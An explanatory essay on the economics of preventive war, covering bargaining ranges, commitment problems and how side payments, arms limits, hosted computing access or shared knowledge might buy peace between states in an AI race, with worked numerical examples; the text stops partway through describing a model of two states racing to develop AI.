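# Side payments and hidden capabilities in bargaining over preventive war

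## Why rivals might pay each other instead of fighting

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to overtake it later and would rather fight while its chances are still good. The attacker does not think the rival is about to strike. Political scientists and economists often study such wars as failures of bargaining, because fighting destroys things that both sides value and the two could in principle settle and divide what they save. One way to reach a settlement is a side payment (or transfer), which is something of value that one rival gives the other in return for peace or restraint, apart from whatever they are quarrelling over. It could be money or, in a rivalry over AI, a share of the income from AI, access to computing power, or technical knowledge.

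AI has revived interest in the subject. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that acquires powerful AI well before anyone else. Foreign governments might attack because they fear it will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way by every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest note that the writers they cite differ dramatically on how likely such an attack is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) tentatively argues that it is unlikely, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Still, a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

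### Preventive and pre-emptive war

A pre-emptive war is an attack on a rival that seems about to attack. Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes it from preventive war by motive. Pre-emptors do not want a war but think one is coming and want the advantage of moving first, while preventers want a war in the short term because they expect a worse one, or worse bargains, if they wait. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. They would have this problem even if neither were getting faster with a gun, whereas the preventer's problem comes entirely from change over time.

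Levy writes that even a limited shift in power can lead a declining state to attack, especially when the shift carries its rival across a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for that reason. But many declining states have not attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting the bomb.

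Scholars disagree about how much the preventive motive matters. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, whereas Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. Both could be right if the motive is common but usually leads to war only in combination with other causes. In that case, a payment that removed the motive would prevent some wars but not others.

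### The range of deals that beat war

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Each side's war payoff, meaning what it expects from fighting, is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its cost of fighting. In an invented example, the prize is worth 1, the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning it, and war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger side then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and the weaker side expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These payoffs add up to 0.8, which is less than the value of the prize because fighting would cost the two sides 0.2 in total. Both sides would therefore do better than war under any peaceful split that gives the stronger side more than 0.5 but less than 0.7, since the weaker side would then keep more than 0.3.

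This interval is the bargaining range. If p is side A's chance of winning, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, it runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is simply the sum of the costs, which means that a more terrible war leaves more room for a deal: with costs of 0.3 each, the range in the illustration would stretch from 0.3 to 0.9. (Costs here count relative to the stakes. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if the war would be mild.)

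A side payment can prevent war when rivals cannot redivide the prize. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the stronger side holds only 0.4 of the prize today and nobody can move the border. War is worth 0.5 to the stronger side, so it would gain by attacking. If the weaker side hands over something worth between 0.1 and 0.3, both again do better than in a war.

Fearon makes three assumptions to show that the range exists. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it. The second is that the good is finely divisible. The third is that leaders are not risk-seeking, so they would not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. He thinks few leaders have been risk-seeking, with Hitler a possible exception. Levy gives some reason to be less sure, because psychologists find that people tend to take more risk when they face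 losses, as a declining state does.

The bargaining range is closely related to a famous argument in economics. In 1960, Ronald Coase wrote about people whose activities harm one another and who can buy and sell the right to cause that harm. According to the Coase theorem, as Baliga and Sjöström (2013) state it in *Bargaining and War*, rational parties who bargain freely, with full information and unrestricted transfers, will reach the outcome with the largest total value. War never has the largest total value, so under these conditions rational rivals should always find a peaceful deal, if necessary with one paying the other.

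States do sometimes pay each other to settle disputes. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay give an example in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. In 2008, the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and hurt Brazilian exporters. The United States kept its subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year instead. Although this dispute was over trade and involved no military force, the deal has the structure the theorem describes.

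The argument shows that a deal exists, but not where in the range it will fall. If the weaker side in the illustration can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 0.5 and keep the whole saving. If the stronger side makes the offer, it will take 0.7. Peace also does not stop rivals from arming. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström adapt from earlier work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, a poor country and a rich one never fight when they know everything about each other, but both still build weapons because weapons determine the size of the payment.

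### What can break the argument

Wars happen, so something in the Coase argument must often fail. Fearon offers three explanations that are consistent with rational leaders on both sides.

Private information is one of them. Suppose the weaker side in the illustration believes that its chance of winning is 70 percent instead of 40. It will hold out for at least 0.6, the stronger side still wants 0.5, and no split of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. But ignorance alone doesn't explain a war, since both sides would gain by sharing their information. There must also be a motive to misrepresent it. A weak state can get a better deal by posing as a strong one, and a strong state may have to hide its plans for them to work. A side that cannot see its rival's strength must choose between a generous offer and a smaller one that the rival may refuse.

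Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 shows how hidden capabilities can combine with a shift in power. Levy lists three preventive motives for Japanese leaders: the coming completion of the trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused, sure that it would win and that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Fearon thinks Japan could not simply have told the Russians how strong it was, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

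Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides have the same information and prefer a certain deal to war, but one of them will later gain by breaking the deal. Fearon places preventive war under this heading. The rising side can promise to stay modest once it is strong, but it will then have more leverage and will use it. The declining side attacks because it fears, in his words, "the peace it will have to accept" rather than an invasion. This can happen without malice or confusion on either side. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could foresee that Austria-Hungary would have to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia had grown stronger. The danger grows as the expected power shift becomes larger relative to the costs of war.

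AI could make such promises even harder to believe. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, a sum that looks like a heavy penalty today may later seem trivial to the state that would have to forfeit it.

Finally, rivals may fight because the good they both want cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts this explanation in principle but finds it the least persuasive of the three, largely because one side can compensate the other with a side payment. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war happened anyway. The two candidates for the Spanish throne could in theory have alternated, but domestic politics ruled that out. Fearon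 thinks that such politics, more than the nature of the good, is usually the obstacle.

Eleven years later Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. If the prize in the earlier illustration is all or nothing, war gives the sides 0.5 and 0.3. If they instead draw lots with the same 60 and 40 percent odds, they expect 0.6 and 0.4, so both are better off even though the prize cannot be divided. But the loser of the draw, left with nothing, can still go to war and expect 0.5 or 0.3 from it. Powell compares this with two firms that would save money by going to arbitration, provided that the loser cannot then take the case to court. The same argument applies to leaders who like to gamble, since they too would prefer a lottery without the losses of war. The logic seems right, although it does not make thrones or holy places any easier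 to bargain over in practice. It leaves two basic obstacles to a deal, hidden information and promises that will not hold.

### What transferable utility assumes away

The "unrestricted transfers" in the Coase argument refer to what economists call transferable utility, the assumption that one party can transfer value to another so that the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses. Baliga and Sjöström model this with a good they call butter. Each unit gives whoever consumes it one unit of utility, and one country can give the other any amount. They prove that with full information, there is no war even if neither country can commit to future actions.

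Fearon's fully informed states still fight preventive wars because the rising side cannot commit to future concessions and can offer only a limited amount now. In his model, the most it can offer before the power shift is the whole disputed good for that one period, which is sometimes less than the declining side expects from fighting. A large enough payment from outside the dispute, delivered today, raises that limit, so the declining side no longer has to rely on the rising side's promises. The declining side must still keep the peace once it has the money, and the models assume that a side which accepts a payment does not attack in the same round.

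Real states can pay only a limited amount. Baliga and Sjöström model a country that can pay only out of its current output. It cannot borrow to pay more, because foreign lenders know that nobody can force a sovereign state to repay. It may also be unable to hand over its main asset in peacetime, such as the skills of its engineers or land that a taboo prevents it from ceding. If an attacker values that asset enough, the country's entire current output will not buy peace, and war follows even though neither side has hidden information. Kennard and colleagues also limit payments and find that a sufficiently large power shift leads to war. They add that when information is hidden, allowing side payments can even make agreement less likely.

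The assumption that value transfers one for one is just as strong. In the illustration with the fixed border, the stronger side needed at least 0.1 to stay at peace, and the weaker side would give up at most 0.3. If half the value is lost in the transfer, the weaker side must give up 0.2 to deliver 0.1, so a deal is still possible. If less than a third arrives, no deal is possible. The assumption also ignores the possibility that the receiver will use the payment to build weapons, and that some people will refuse to trade whatever the offer. Baliga and Sjöström mention the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II, whose faith kept him from making deals with Protestants even when they would have served his empire well.

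### Two directions of payment

A state whose power is growing can compensate a declining rival for letting the power shift happen. Fearon cites a version of this from classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals "compensation", partly to reduce the incentive for a preventive war against them. For AI, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a pact in which the United States and China agree, before either knows which will build superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

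A leading state that paid a rival would be acting in its own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the leading state won. Patell and Guest make this argument in defense of reassuring a rival, and it also answers readers who object to making any concessions to adversaries.

A payment for restraint gives a state that could arm a reason not to. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes such an arrangement for AI, in which countries receive computing power, access to AI systems or a share of the proceeds in exchange for complying with safety protocols.

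Either the payer or the recipient can break the deal, depending on the kind of payment. A rising side that has promised to share can stop paying once it is strong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that the winner of a race to superintelligence would no longer have any incentive to share power. When a state is instead paid for restraint, it can keep the money and arm in secret.

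## Testing whether a transfer could work if capabilities were known

Secrecy usually makes a deal harder, so the first step is to check whether a proposed transfer would work if both rivals knew each other's strength, costs and prospects. Rivals may fight even with this knowledge. Powell, drawing on Fearon's work on civil wars, notes that the two sides usually understand each other well after a few years of fighting, yet continue. He also cites Britain in 1939. On his reading, the British government fought because it had become increasingly sure what Hitler's demands were and would not meet them, not because it had underestimated them.

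### How a large power shift causes war

Powell imagines two rivals who divide a new prize every period, such as the revenue of a province. Either can go to war at any time, and the winner keeps all the prizes from then on. Neither can commit to a future division.

Suppose one side is weak now but rising. To keep the peace, it must offer the declining side at least as much as that side expects from fighting today. It can offer up to all of today's prize and a share of the later ones. But once it is strong, it could get more by fighting than it could today, and the declining side won't believe a promise that would leave it with less than that. The most the rising side can credibly offer is therefore the value of all the prizes minus what it will later be able to get by fighting. If that is less than the declining side's war payoff today, the declining side attacks.

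In symbols, let V be the total value of the prizes from today onwards, D₁ the declining side's war payoff today, and R₁ and R₂ the rising side's war payoffs today and in the next period. The discount factor δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. War follows if D₁ > V − δR₂. Subtracting R₁ from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's general inequality:

δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁)

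The left side of the inequality is the power shift from one period to the next, measured in war payoffs. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is everything the two adversaries could share in peace minus what each could get by fighting. War follows when the power shift is larger than the surplus.

The inequality simplifies when both sides care about the future almost as much as the present and war destroys a fraction d of the value in dispute. A rise of Δ in one side's chance of winning then leads to war if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. Powell shows that the same condition explains pre-emptive war, because a state that negotiates instead of striking strengthens its rival by giving it the chance to strike first.

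### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two states contest a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period and 0.3 in the second. War costs each side 0.3, and a war in the first period decides who gets both prizes. The rising side makes the offers, which the declining side can accept or answer with war. Neither side discounts the future.

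In the second period, the declining side would expect 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 from a war, so the rising side can offer it nothing. In the first period, the declining side can fight for both prizes at once and expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3, while the rising side expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.1. Without a side payment, the most the rising side can offer is the entire first prize, which is worth 1. The declining side attacks because it knows it would get nothing in the second period, and 1 is less than the 1.3 it expects from war.

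Both sides lose from war, since they would have 2 to share in peace and only 1.4 after war. If the rising side gives up the first prize and adds 0.3 from other funds, the declining side gets as much from peace as from war, and a slightly larger payment would make it prefer peace. The rising side ends up with 0.7.

| Outcome in the illustration | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.1 |
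| Peace, with the first prize given up but no side payment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Peace, with the first prize given up and a payment of 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The middle row shows the peace the rising side most prefers, but the declining side won't accept it. The rising side would still gain from any payment below 0.9.

Chadefaux (2011) analyses a two-period game of the same kind in *Bargaining over power*. He finds that, if neither side discounts the future, the declining side attacks whenever the rising side's later chance of winning is more than twice its present chance. Here the later chance is 0.7 and twice the present chance is 0.4, so the condition is met, and the difference of 0.3 is exactly the necessary payment.

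The cost of war does not appear in this rule because it has two effects that cancel. A higher cost makes the declining side less willing to fight now, but it also weakens that side's threat in the second period, so it expects a worse deal then. If war cost each side only 0.1, the necessary payment would still be 0.3. Higher costs reduce the payment only once they are so high that the declining side has no threat left in the second period. At a cost of 0.4 the payment falls to 0.2, and at 0.6 the first prize is enough without any payment. A higher cost also makes the rising side willing to pay more.

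Whether a payment is needed also depends on who makes the offers. The rising side would accept 0.4 of the second prize rather than fight for it. If the declining side could make the final take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would keep the other 0.6, peace would be worth up to 1.6 to it, and it would need no payment. Powell's inequality does not hold in the illustration, because the rising side's war payoff goes up by only 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4, while the surplus is 0.6. When the inequality does hold, the shift is so large that war follows however the two sides bargain. Smaller shifts can still lead to war if the rising side has most of the bargaining power. Giving the declining side a lasting say in later negotiations could therefore replace some of the money, provided the rising side could not take it away.

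The illustration leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell argues that a state may prefer war to a peace it can keep if keeping it means paying for deterrence indefinitely. President Eisenhower raised this worry in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A side payment to such a state would have to compensate it for its future military spending as well as its weaker bargaining position.

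### How large the payment can become

The payment of 0.3 is for an illustration with only two prizes at stake. Suppose there are ten periods, with the power shift still coming after the first. War now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 = 7.7 to the declining side. In peace it would get the first prize, and after that only what its weaker threat could extract, which is 0.3 × 9 − 0.3 = 2.4. The payment would therefore have to be 4.3, more than four times the prize of a single period. The rising side would still gain by paying, since it would keep 2.3 and expects only 1.7 from war, but it would have to make the payment at the start, before it has risen.

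Powell's inequality holds in this longer version because the rising side's war payoff jumps by 4.3 while the surplus is still 0.6. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove a similar result for an endless rivalry in *Causes of War*. If both sides are patient enough and cannot make binding long-term agreements, no series of short-term deals over the disputed good can keep the peace under any bargaining procedure, because one period's prize is too small compared with the future at stake.

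Patience makes war more attractive in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because the losses from fighting come once and the gain lasts forever. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model, patience instead helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other later. Baliga and Sjöström point out that war in their model eliminates the loser, so nobody is left to punish the attacker.

The rising side may simply not have enough money. In the model of Kennard and colleagues, which limits transfers, the declining side makes the offers, unlike in the illustration. The two sides also bargain over a policy, and some versions of that policy create more total value than others. A tariff would be one example. As the power shift grows, the outcome changes in four steps:

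- If the shift is small, the two sides bargain as they would without it, and there is no war.
- If it is somewhat larger, the rising side compensates the declining side with a transfer, and the policy stays at the level that creates the most value.
- If the necessary transfer exceeds the budget, the rising side makes up the difference by accepting a worse policy. There is still peace, but some value is wasted.
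- If the shift is larger still, no peaceful deal exists and war always follows.

A budget of 0.2 in the two-period illustration gives a similar pattern. If the rising side's later chance of winning is at most 40 percent, the first prize alone keeps the peace. Between 40 and 60 percent, peace also requires a payment, which the rising side can afford. At 70 percent, the rising side is short by 0.1. But suppose it can also concede something that it values at 0.2 and the declining side values at only 0.1. The transfer is wasteful, but it prevents the war and leaves the rising side with 0.6 instead of 0.1. A shortage of money therefore does not rule out a deal if the rising side has something else that the declining side wants.

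### Why the payment must come before the power shift

In the second period of the illustration, the power shift is complete and the declining side can no longer gain anything by fighting, so the rising side has no reason to pay it. A promise to pay 0.3 at that point is therefore worthless, and the money must arrive while the declining side can still attack.

Paying at that point is difficult because the rising side may not yet have the wealth it expects to have later. It also cannot easily borrow against that wealth, because a lender would have to rely on the same kind of promise that the declining side refuses to believe.

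Early payment also creates the opposite danger, that the declining side will take the payment and attack anyway. After receiving 0.3, it still has an 80 percent chance of winning. If it attacks at once, it keeps the 0.3 and expects another 1.3 from the war, for a total of 1.6, compared with 1.3 from peace. The models assume that this doesn't happen, but real states cannot bind themselves to stay at peace unless something else holds them to it.

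For this reason, Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, doubt that a single payment can buy peace unless it makes war much less attractive. They mention a legend in which the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him with less reason to conquer the city.

Their remedy is to pay in instalments. In their model, a weaker country makes a continuous stream of payments to a potential aggressor, which can start a war at any moment. The weaker country sets the payments so that the aggressor never does better by attacking than by waiting for the next one. It keeps paying because it would lose less by making all the payments than by fighting a war, and because it believes that paying less would bring a war. No outside authority has to enforce the deal. Medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions,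 and the Mongols collected modest but regular tribute from lands they threatened.

Schwarz and Sonin prove that a stream of payments that keeps the peace always exists if each extra unit of wealth is worth the same to a country however rich or poor it is. Peace can fail if losses hurt more as a country gets poorer and the payments strengthen the receiver. The weaker country may then foresee ever larger demands and prefer to fight early.

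Preventive war adds a difficulty missing from their model. Their aggressor can threaten war indefinitely, so the weaker country keeps paying, but a declining side loses its threat once power shifts. At the end of the first period in the illustration, the declining side could still fight for the second prize alone and expect 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. To prevent this, the rising side must still owe it at least 0.5 at that moment. It could do this by handing over 0.8 during the period and holding back 0.5 until the end. But if the last instalment arrives just before the power shift, the declining side can take it and still attack, and if it is due just after, the rising side can refuse to hand it over.

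The problem is much smaller when power shifts gradually. If the declining side's chance of winning falls gradually from 0.8 to 0.3 between the two periods, the amount still owed to it can shrink at the same pace, from 0.5 to nothing, so neither side has much to gain by cheating at any one moment. If the shift happens all at once, as it might with a new weapon, the rising side must pay a large sum at the most dangerous time. A third party that both sides trust could hold the money and release it afterwards, but rivals on the verge of war may not find one.

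### Bargaining away part of the future power

Chadefaux asks why the rising side does not give up some of the strength that frightens its rival. He lets the two sides also negotiate over the military resources that determine each side's chance of winning. With full information, war never happens in this version of his model, however large or rapid the expected power shift, because the rising side can offer to keep the military balance as it is. The declining side then has nothing to fear from waiting.

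In the illustration, the rising side needs to give up only part of its growth. Suppose it limits its later chance of winning to 40 percent instead of 70. The declining side can then expect 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from a war in the second period, so the rising side must offer it that much. With the first prize, the declining side gets 1.3 in total and has no reason to attack. The rising side keeps 0.7, the same as if it had paid 0.3 in money. Combining a limit of 50 percent with a payment of 0.1 works equally well.

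Limiting power has two advantages over promising money. A state that has scrapped its warships cannot easily use them to extract a better deal later, so its rival does not have to trust its intentions. The rising side also does not have to raise a large sum before it has grown rich.

States have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States had been planning a navy "second to none", and the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor them and fine violators, which made it harder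 for either to prepare for war unnoticed.

It is hard to know whether any of these agreements prevented a war. Britain and the United States seem unlikely enemies in hindsight, although one of President Wilson's advisers wrote in 1919 that their relations were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before 1914. Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than the record suggests, because states that foresee their growth alarming others often hold back without signing anything. This is plausible but hard to test, because a state that holds back out of fear may look like one that never wanted to expand.

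Chadefaux also explains when bargaining over power fails. Some capabilities, such as experience, morale and technical knowledge, are hard or impossible to give up. He does not think this usually prevents a deal, because these capabilities need material resources to be effective, and a state can reduce those instead. The problem is more serious when a capability cannot be divided, as with a first nuclear weapon, which a state either has or does not have. A rising state that gives up the bomb may become the vulnerable party, but if it keeps the bomb, it may not have conceded enough. Money is easier to divide, so a payment could make up the difference.

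Limits on weapons may also leave the deeper causes of a power shift untouched. A country that destroys part of its fleet can still have the faster-growing economy, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would slow its growth to reassure its neighbours. He finds that when the things states enjoy also make them powerful, war can occur if the two sides value the future differently. The danger arises when the rising side is impatient, and so unwilling to give up much today, while the declining side is patient and cares a great deal about the future. He suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might fit this description, but warns that nobody can directly observe how patient a state is.

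Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians saw the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and an assassin tried to kill Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it, that year. Even a leader who survives such opposition cannot guarantee that a successor will respect the limits.

A state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. Chadefaux shows in a simplified three-country model that this can make war rational even when everyone has full information and can bargain over power. The more neighbours a rising state has, the more it loses by disarming to reassure one of them. Paying that rival money may then be better, since the rising state can keep its weapons.

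## Choosing between money, services, computing power and knowledge

A rival that receives money can spend it on weapons. Other transfers may strengthen the rival more directly. Computing power can run military software as easily as hospital record systems, and a rival keeps technical knowledge once it has learned it. A transfer that gives a rival less reason to attack can therefore also make an attack more likely to succeed, and how much more likely depends on what is transferred.

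### A richer rival has more to lose

Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, study two countries that know everything about each other but cannot make binding agreements. Either country can begin by transferring some of its resources to the other. Each then decides whether to declare war. If either does, both choose how much of their resources to spend on fighting, and the winner takes everything that is left. Neither can borrow, so a transfer increases how much the receiver can spend on war. But it also gives the receiver more to lose and leaves the giver with less worth taking. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, a transfer can make the receiver more or less aggressive, depending on which effect is stronger.

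In the simplest version of the model, a country's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on the war. Only the poorer country wants to attack, and only if it is poor enough. Suppose it has 10 percent of the joint resources and the winner recovers nothing spent on fighting. By Beviá and Corchón's formulas, it would spend everything it has on the war and win with a probability of 32 percent. On average, war would leave it with about 22 percent of the joint resources, more than twice what it has in peace.

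If the richer country gives it another 15 percent of the total, the poorer one has a quarter and no longer gains by attacking. Its chance of winning has risen to 50 percent, but war would now consume half of everything, so it could expect only the quarter it already has. The richer country keeps 75 percent, compared with the 47 percent it could have expected from the war it avoided.

The richer country will not want to pay if its rival starts with almost nothing, because the gift needed to prevent war would cost more than the war. In the simplest version of the model, this can happen only when the poorer country has less than 2.9 percent of the joint resources. To get a rough idea of how often transfers help, Beviá and Corchón treat all combinations of inequality and war costs as equally likely. War then breaks out in 39 percent of cases without transfers and in under 5 percent with them.

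Transfers can fail completely when fighting is nearly free, meaning that the winner recovers almost everything spent on the war. Both countries then put all their resources into fighting, so a would-be attacker spends any gift on arms. Beviá and Corchón prove that no transfer can keep the peace in this situation unless the chance of winning is exactly proportional to spending. Transfers are also useless if the receiver can secretly raise an army and win at no cost.

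Beviá and Corchón's model is not about preventive war, because neither country is rising. Even when they add a second period, each country receives the same resources in both. They find that war happens in the two-period version exactly when it happens in the one-period version.

If the cost of war is fixed, a transfer reduces the receiver's incentive to attack only if it raises the receiver's chance of winning by less than the share of the prize it hands over. Suppose two states share a prize worth 1. A state with share s, probability p of winning and cost of war c gains p − c − s by attacking. A transfer that adds t to its share and Δ to its chance of winning changes that gain by Δ − t. A gift of 10 percent of the prize therefore helps if it adds 5 percentage points to the receiver's chance of winning, and does harm if it adds 15. In the example from Beviá and Corchón's model, a gift of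 15 percent added 18 points, and it kept the peace only because it also made war much more destructive.

### Concessions that shift future power

A concession that strengthens the receiver may also lead to further demands. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines two states that divide territory in every period. The land a state holds now determines its chance of winning a future war. One state demands a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand, which gives that state an apparent reason to fight at once.

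Fearon proves that, under his usual assumptions that goods are divisible and leaders are not risk-seeking, the threatened state will not fight as long as a small change in territory never causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. The state making the demands can then always ask for little enough that its rival prefers to give way. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that a war would cost the threatened state as much as all the territory yields in one period, and that both sides value each period at 90 percent of the one before. By Fearon's formula, the demanding state can then take 1 percent of the territory in every period without causing a war.

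The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects a state's chance of winning a war. If an extra 1 percent of the territory adds less than one percentage point to that chance, almost any starting position leads to a stable and roughly equal division. If it adds more, the state that starts out larger gradually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's territory. There is no war in either case.

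War becomes possible when a concession carries the receiver over a threshold. Baliga and Sjöström work through a case of this kind, illustrated here with invented numbers. One state holds 30 percent of the land and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. If it ever holds 40 percent of the land, its chance jumps to 90 percent, perhaps because it then controls both sides of a mountain range. If patient, it will not accept less than 40 percent of the land forever, since it can expect about 60 percent from fighting. But once it crosses the threshold, its rival can expect to keep only about a tenth of the land, so the rival would rather fight now, while it still has a 40 percent chance of winning.

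Powell sees the same mechanism in preventive war and in bargaining over things that affect the bargainers' future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. This gives a state a reason to transfer computing power or know-how in small steps. If a single delivery would let the receiver build a decisive weapon, the giver may prefer war to making the delivery.

### Transfers that the giver can take back

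The two-period example from the previous section shows how much the form of a transfer can matter. The declining side could expect 1.3 from war and only 1 from peace, so the rising side had to add 0.3. Suppose the rising side now makes the transfer in something with military uses, such as computing power, and that a transfer worth t raises the declining side's chance of winning by a × t in the second period and by b × t in the first.

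Extra strength in the second period makes peace easier to keep. It raises the declining side's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.3 + *at*. After subtracting the 0.3 it would lose by fighting, the declining side has a threat worth *at*. The rising side must concede that much of the second prize, so peace is worth 1 + *t* + *at* to the declining side. Extra strength in the first period makes peace harder to keep. A war at that point decides both prizes, so the extra strength counts twice and an attack is worth 1.3 + 2*bt*.

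If the receiver loses the benefit of the transfer by attacking, peace requires

(1 + a − 2b)t ≥ 0.3

If the receiver keeps the transfer when it attacks, war is worth another t to it, and the condition becomes

(a − 2b)t ≥ 0.3

| Transfer in the illustration | Smallest amount that keeps the peace | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost on attack, a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
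| Kept after attack, a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Lost on attack, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Kept after attack, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | None is enough | – | – |

When the receiver can keep the transfer, the rising side has to give three times as much and ends up with 0.1, the same as it expected from war, so it has no reason to make the deal. The value of the transfer doesn't discourage an attack, because the receiver keeps it whether or not it attacks. Only the added strength in the second period helps. Money with no military effect adds no strength, so no amount of it can prevent an attack.

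Hosted computing is closer to a transfer that the receiver loses by attacking. The receiver runs its programs over a network on chips in the giver's data centres, and the giver can cut the connection when an attack begins. The receiver keeps any chips shipped to its own territory and can use them in the war, so b is probably higher for them than for hosted access. In the table, a b of 0.25 is enough to rule out a deal over hardware, while a deal over access is still possible.

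Hosted access may also have a smaller a, because a government is unlikely to run its most secret military work on a rival's machines, and the giver may restrict how they are used. A smaller a raises the necessary amount of access, but by less than one might expect. If b is still zero, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the amount from 0.2 to about 0.27, and lowering a to zero raises it to 0.3.

Cutting off access does not undo everything, however. If the receiver has already used the giver's computers to design a better missile, it keeps the design. A giver worried about this would have to limit from the start what the receiver can run, and also be ready to disconnect it.

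The rising side's ability to cut off access also creates a risk for the declining side. The illustration assumes that the declining side enjoys the whole transfer in the first period. If part of the access is due after the power shift, the rising side can switch it off, just as it could refuse to pay a late instalment. Chips on the declining side's own soil avoid this risk, so the declining side has good reason to ask for hardware, while the rising side has good reason to prefer hosting.

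### Giving away knowledge

A giver cannot take knowledge back. Sharing it also does not make the giver a less tempting target, as giving away money or land does, because the giver still has the knowledge. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and models a leading country that can share technology with a less advanced one. The technology helps make both consumer goods and weapons. After the decision on sharing, the two countries choose how much to arm, and there is some chance of a conflict over everything they have produced.

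When the laggard's technology improves, both countries arm more heavily. The laggard always gains overall, but the leader may not. If the two countries have equal resources and conflict is certain, a small improvement in the laggard's technology hurts the leader whenever the laggard is less than a third as productive as the leader. A laggard this poor puts all its resources into arms, so the improvement only produces more weapons. Above that threshold, the laggard also makes more goods, and the leader benefits. If the chance of conflict is only 50 percent, the threshold falls to one seventh. A laggard can therefore stay poor because the leader is afraid to help it.

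Camacho and colleagues find some support for this in patent data from 1995 to 2018. Inventors in leading countries were less likely to take out patents in lagging ones when there were sanctions between the countries or the technological gap was large. This evidence is indirect, since patents are public and rarely contain the most sensitive military knowledge.

### Why knowledge can sustain a deal when money cannot

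Despite these dangers, one argument for sharing knowledge does not apply to money. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), is about two states racing to develop AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, one state begins some number of discoveries ahead of the other. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. A discovery brings benefits in every later period. If both states have the knowledge, they split these benefits; otherwise, the one that has it gets them all. Each discovery also has some chance of leading to transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser is harmed.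 Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

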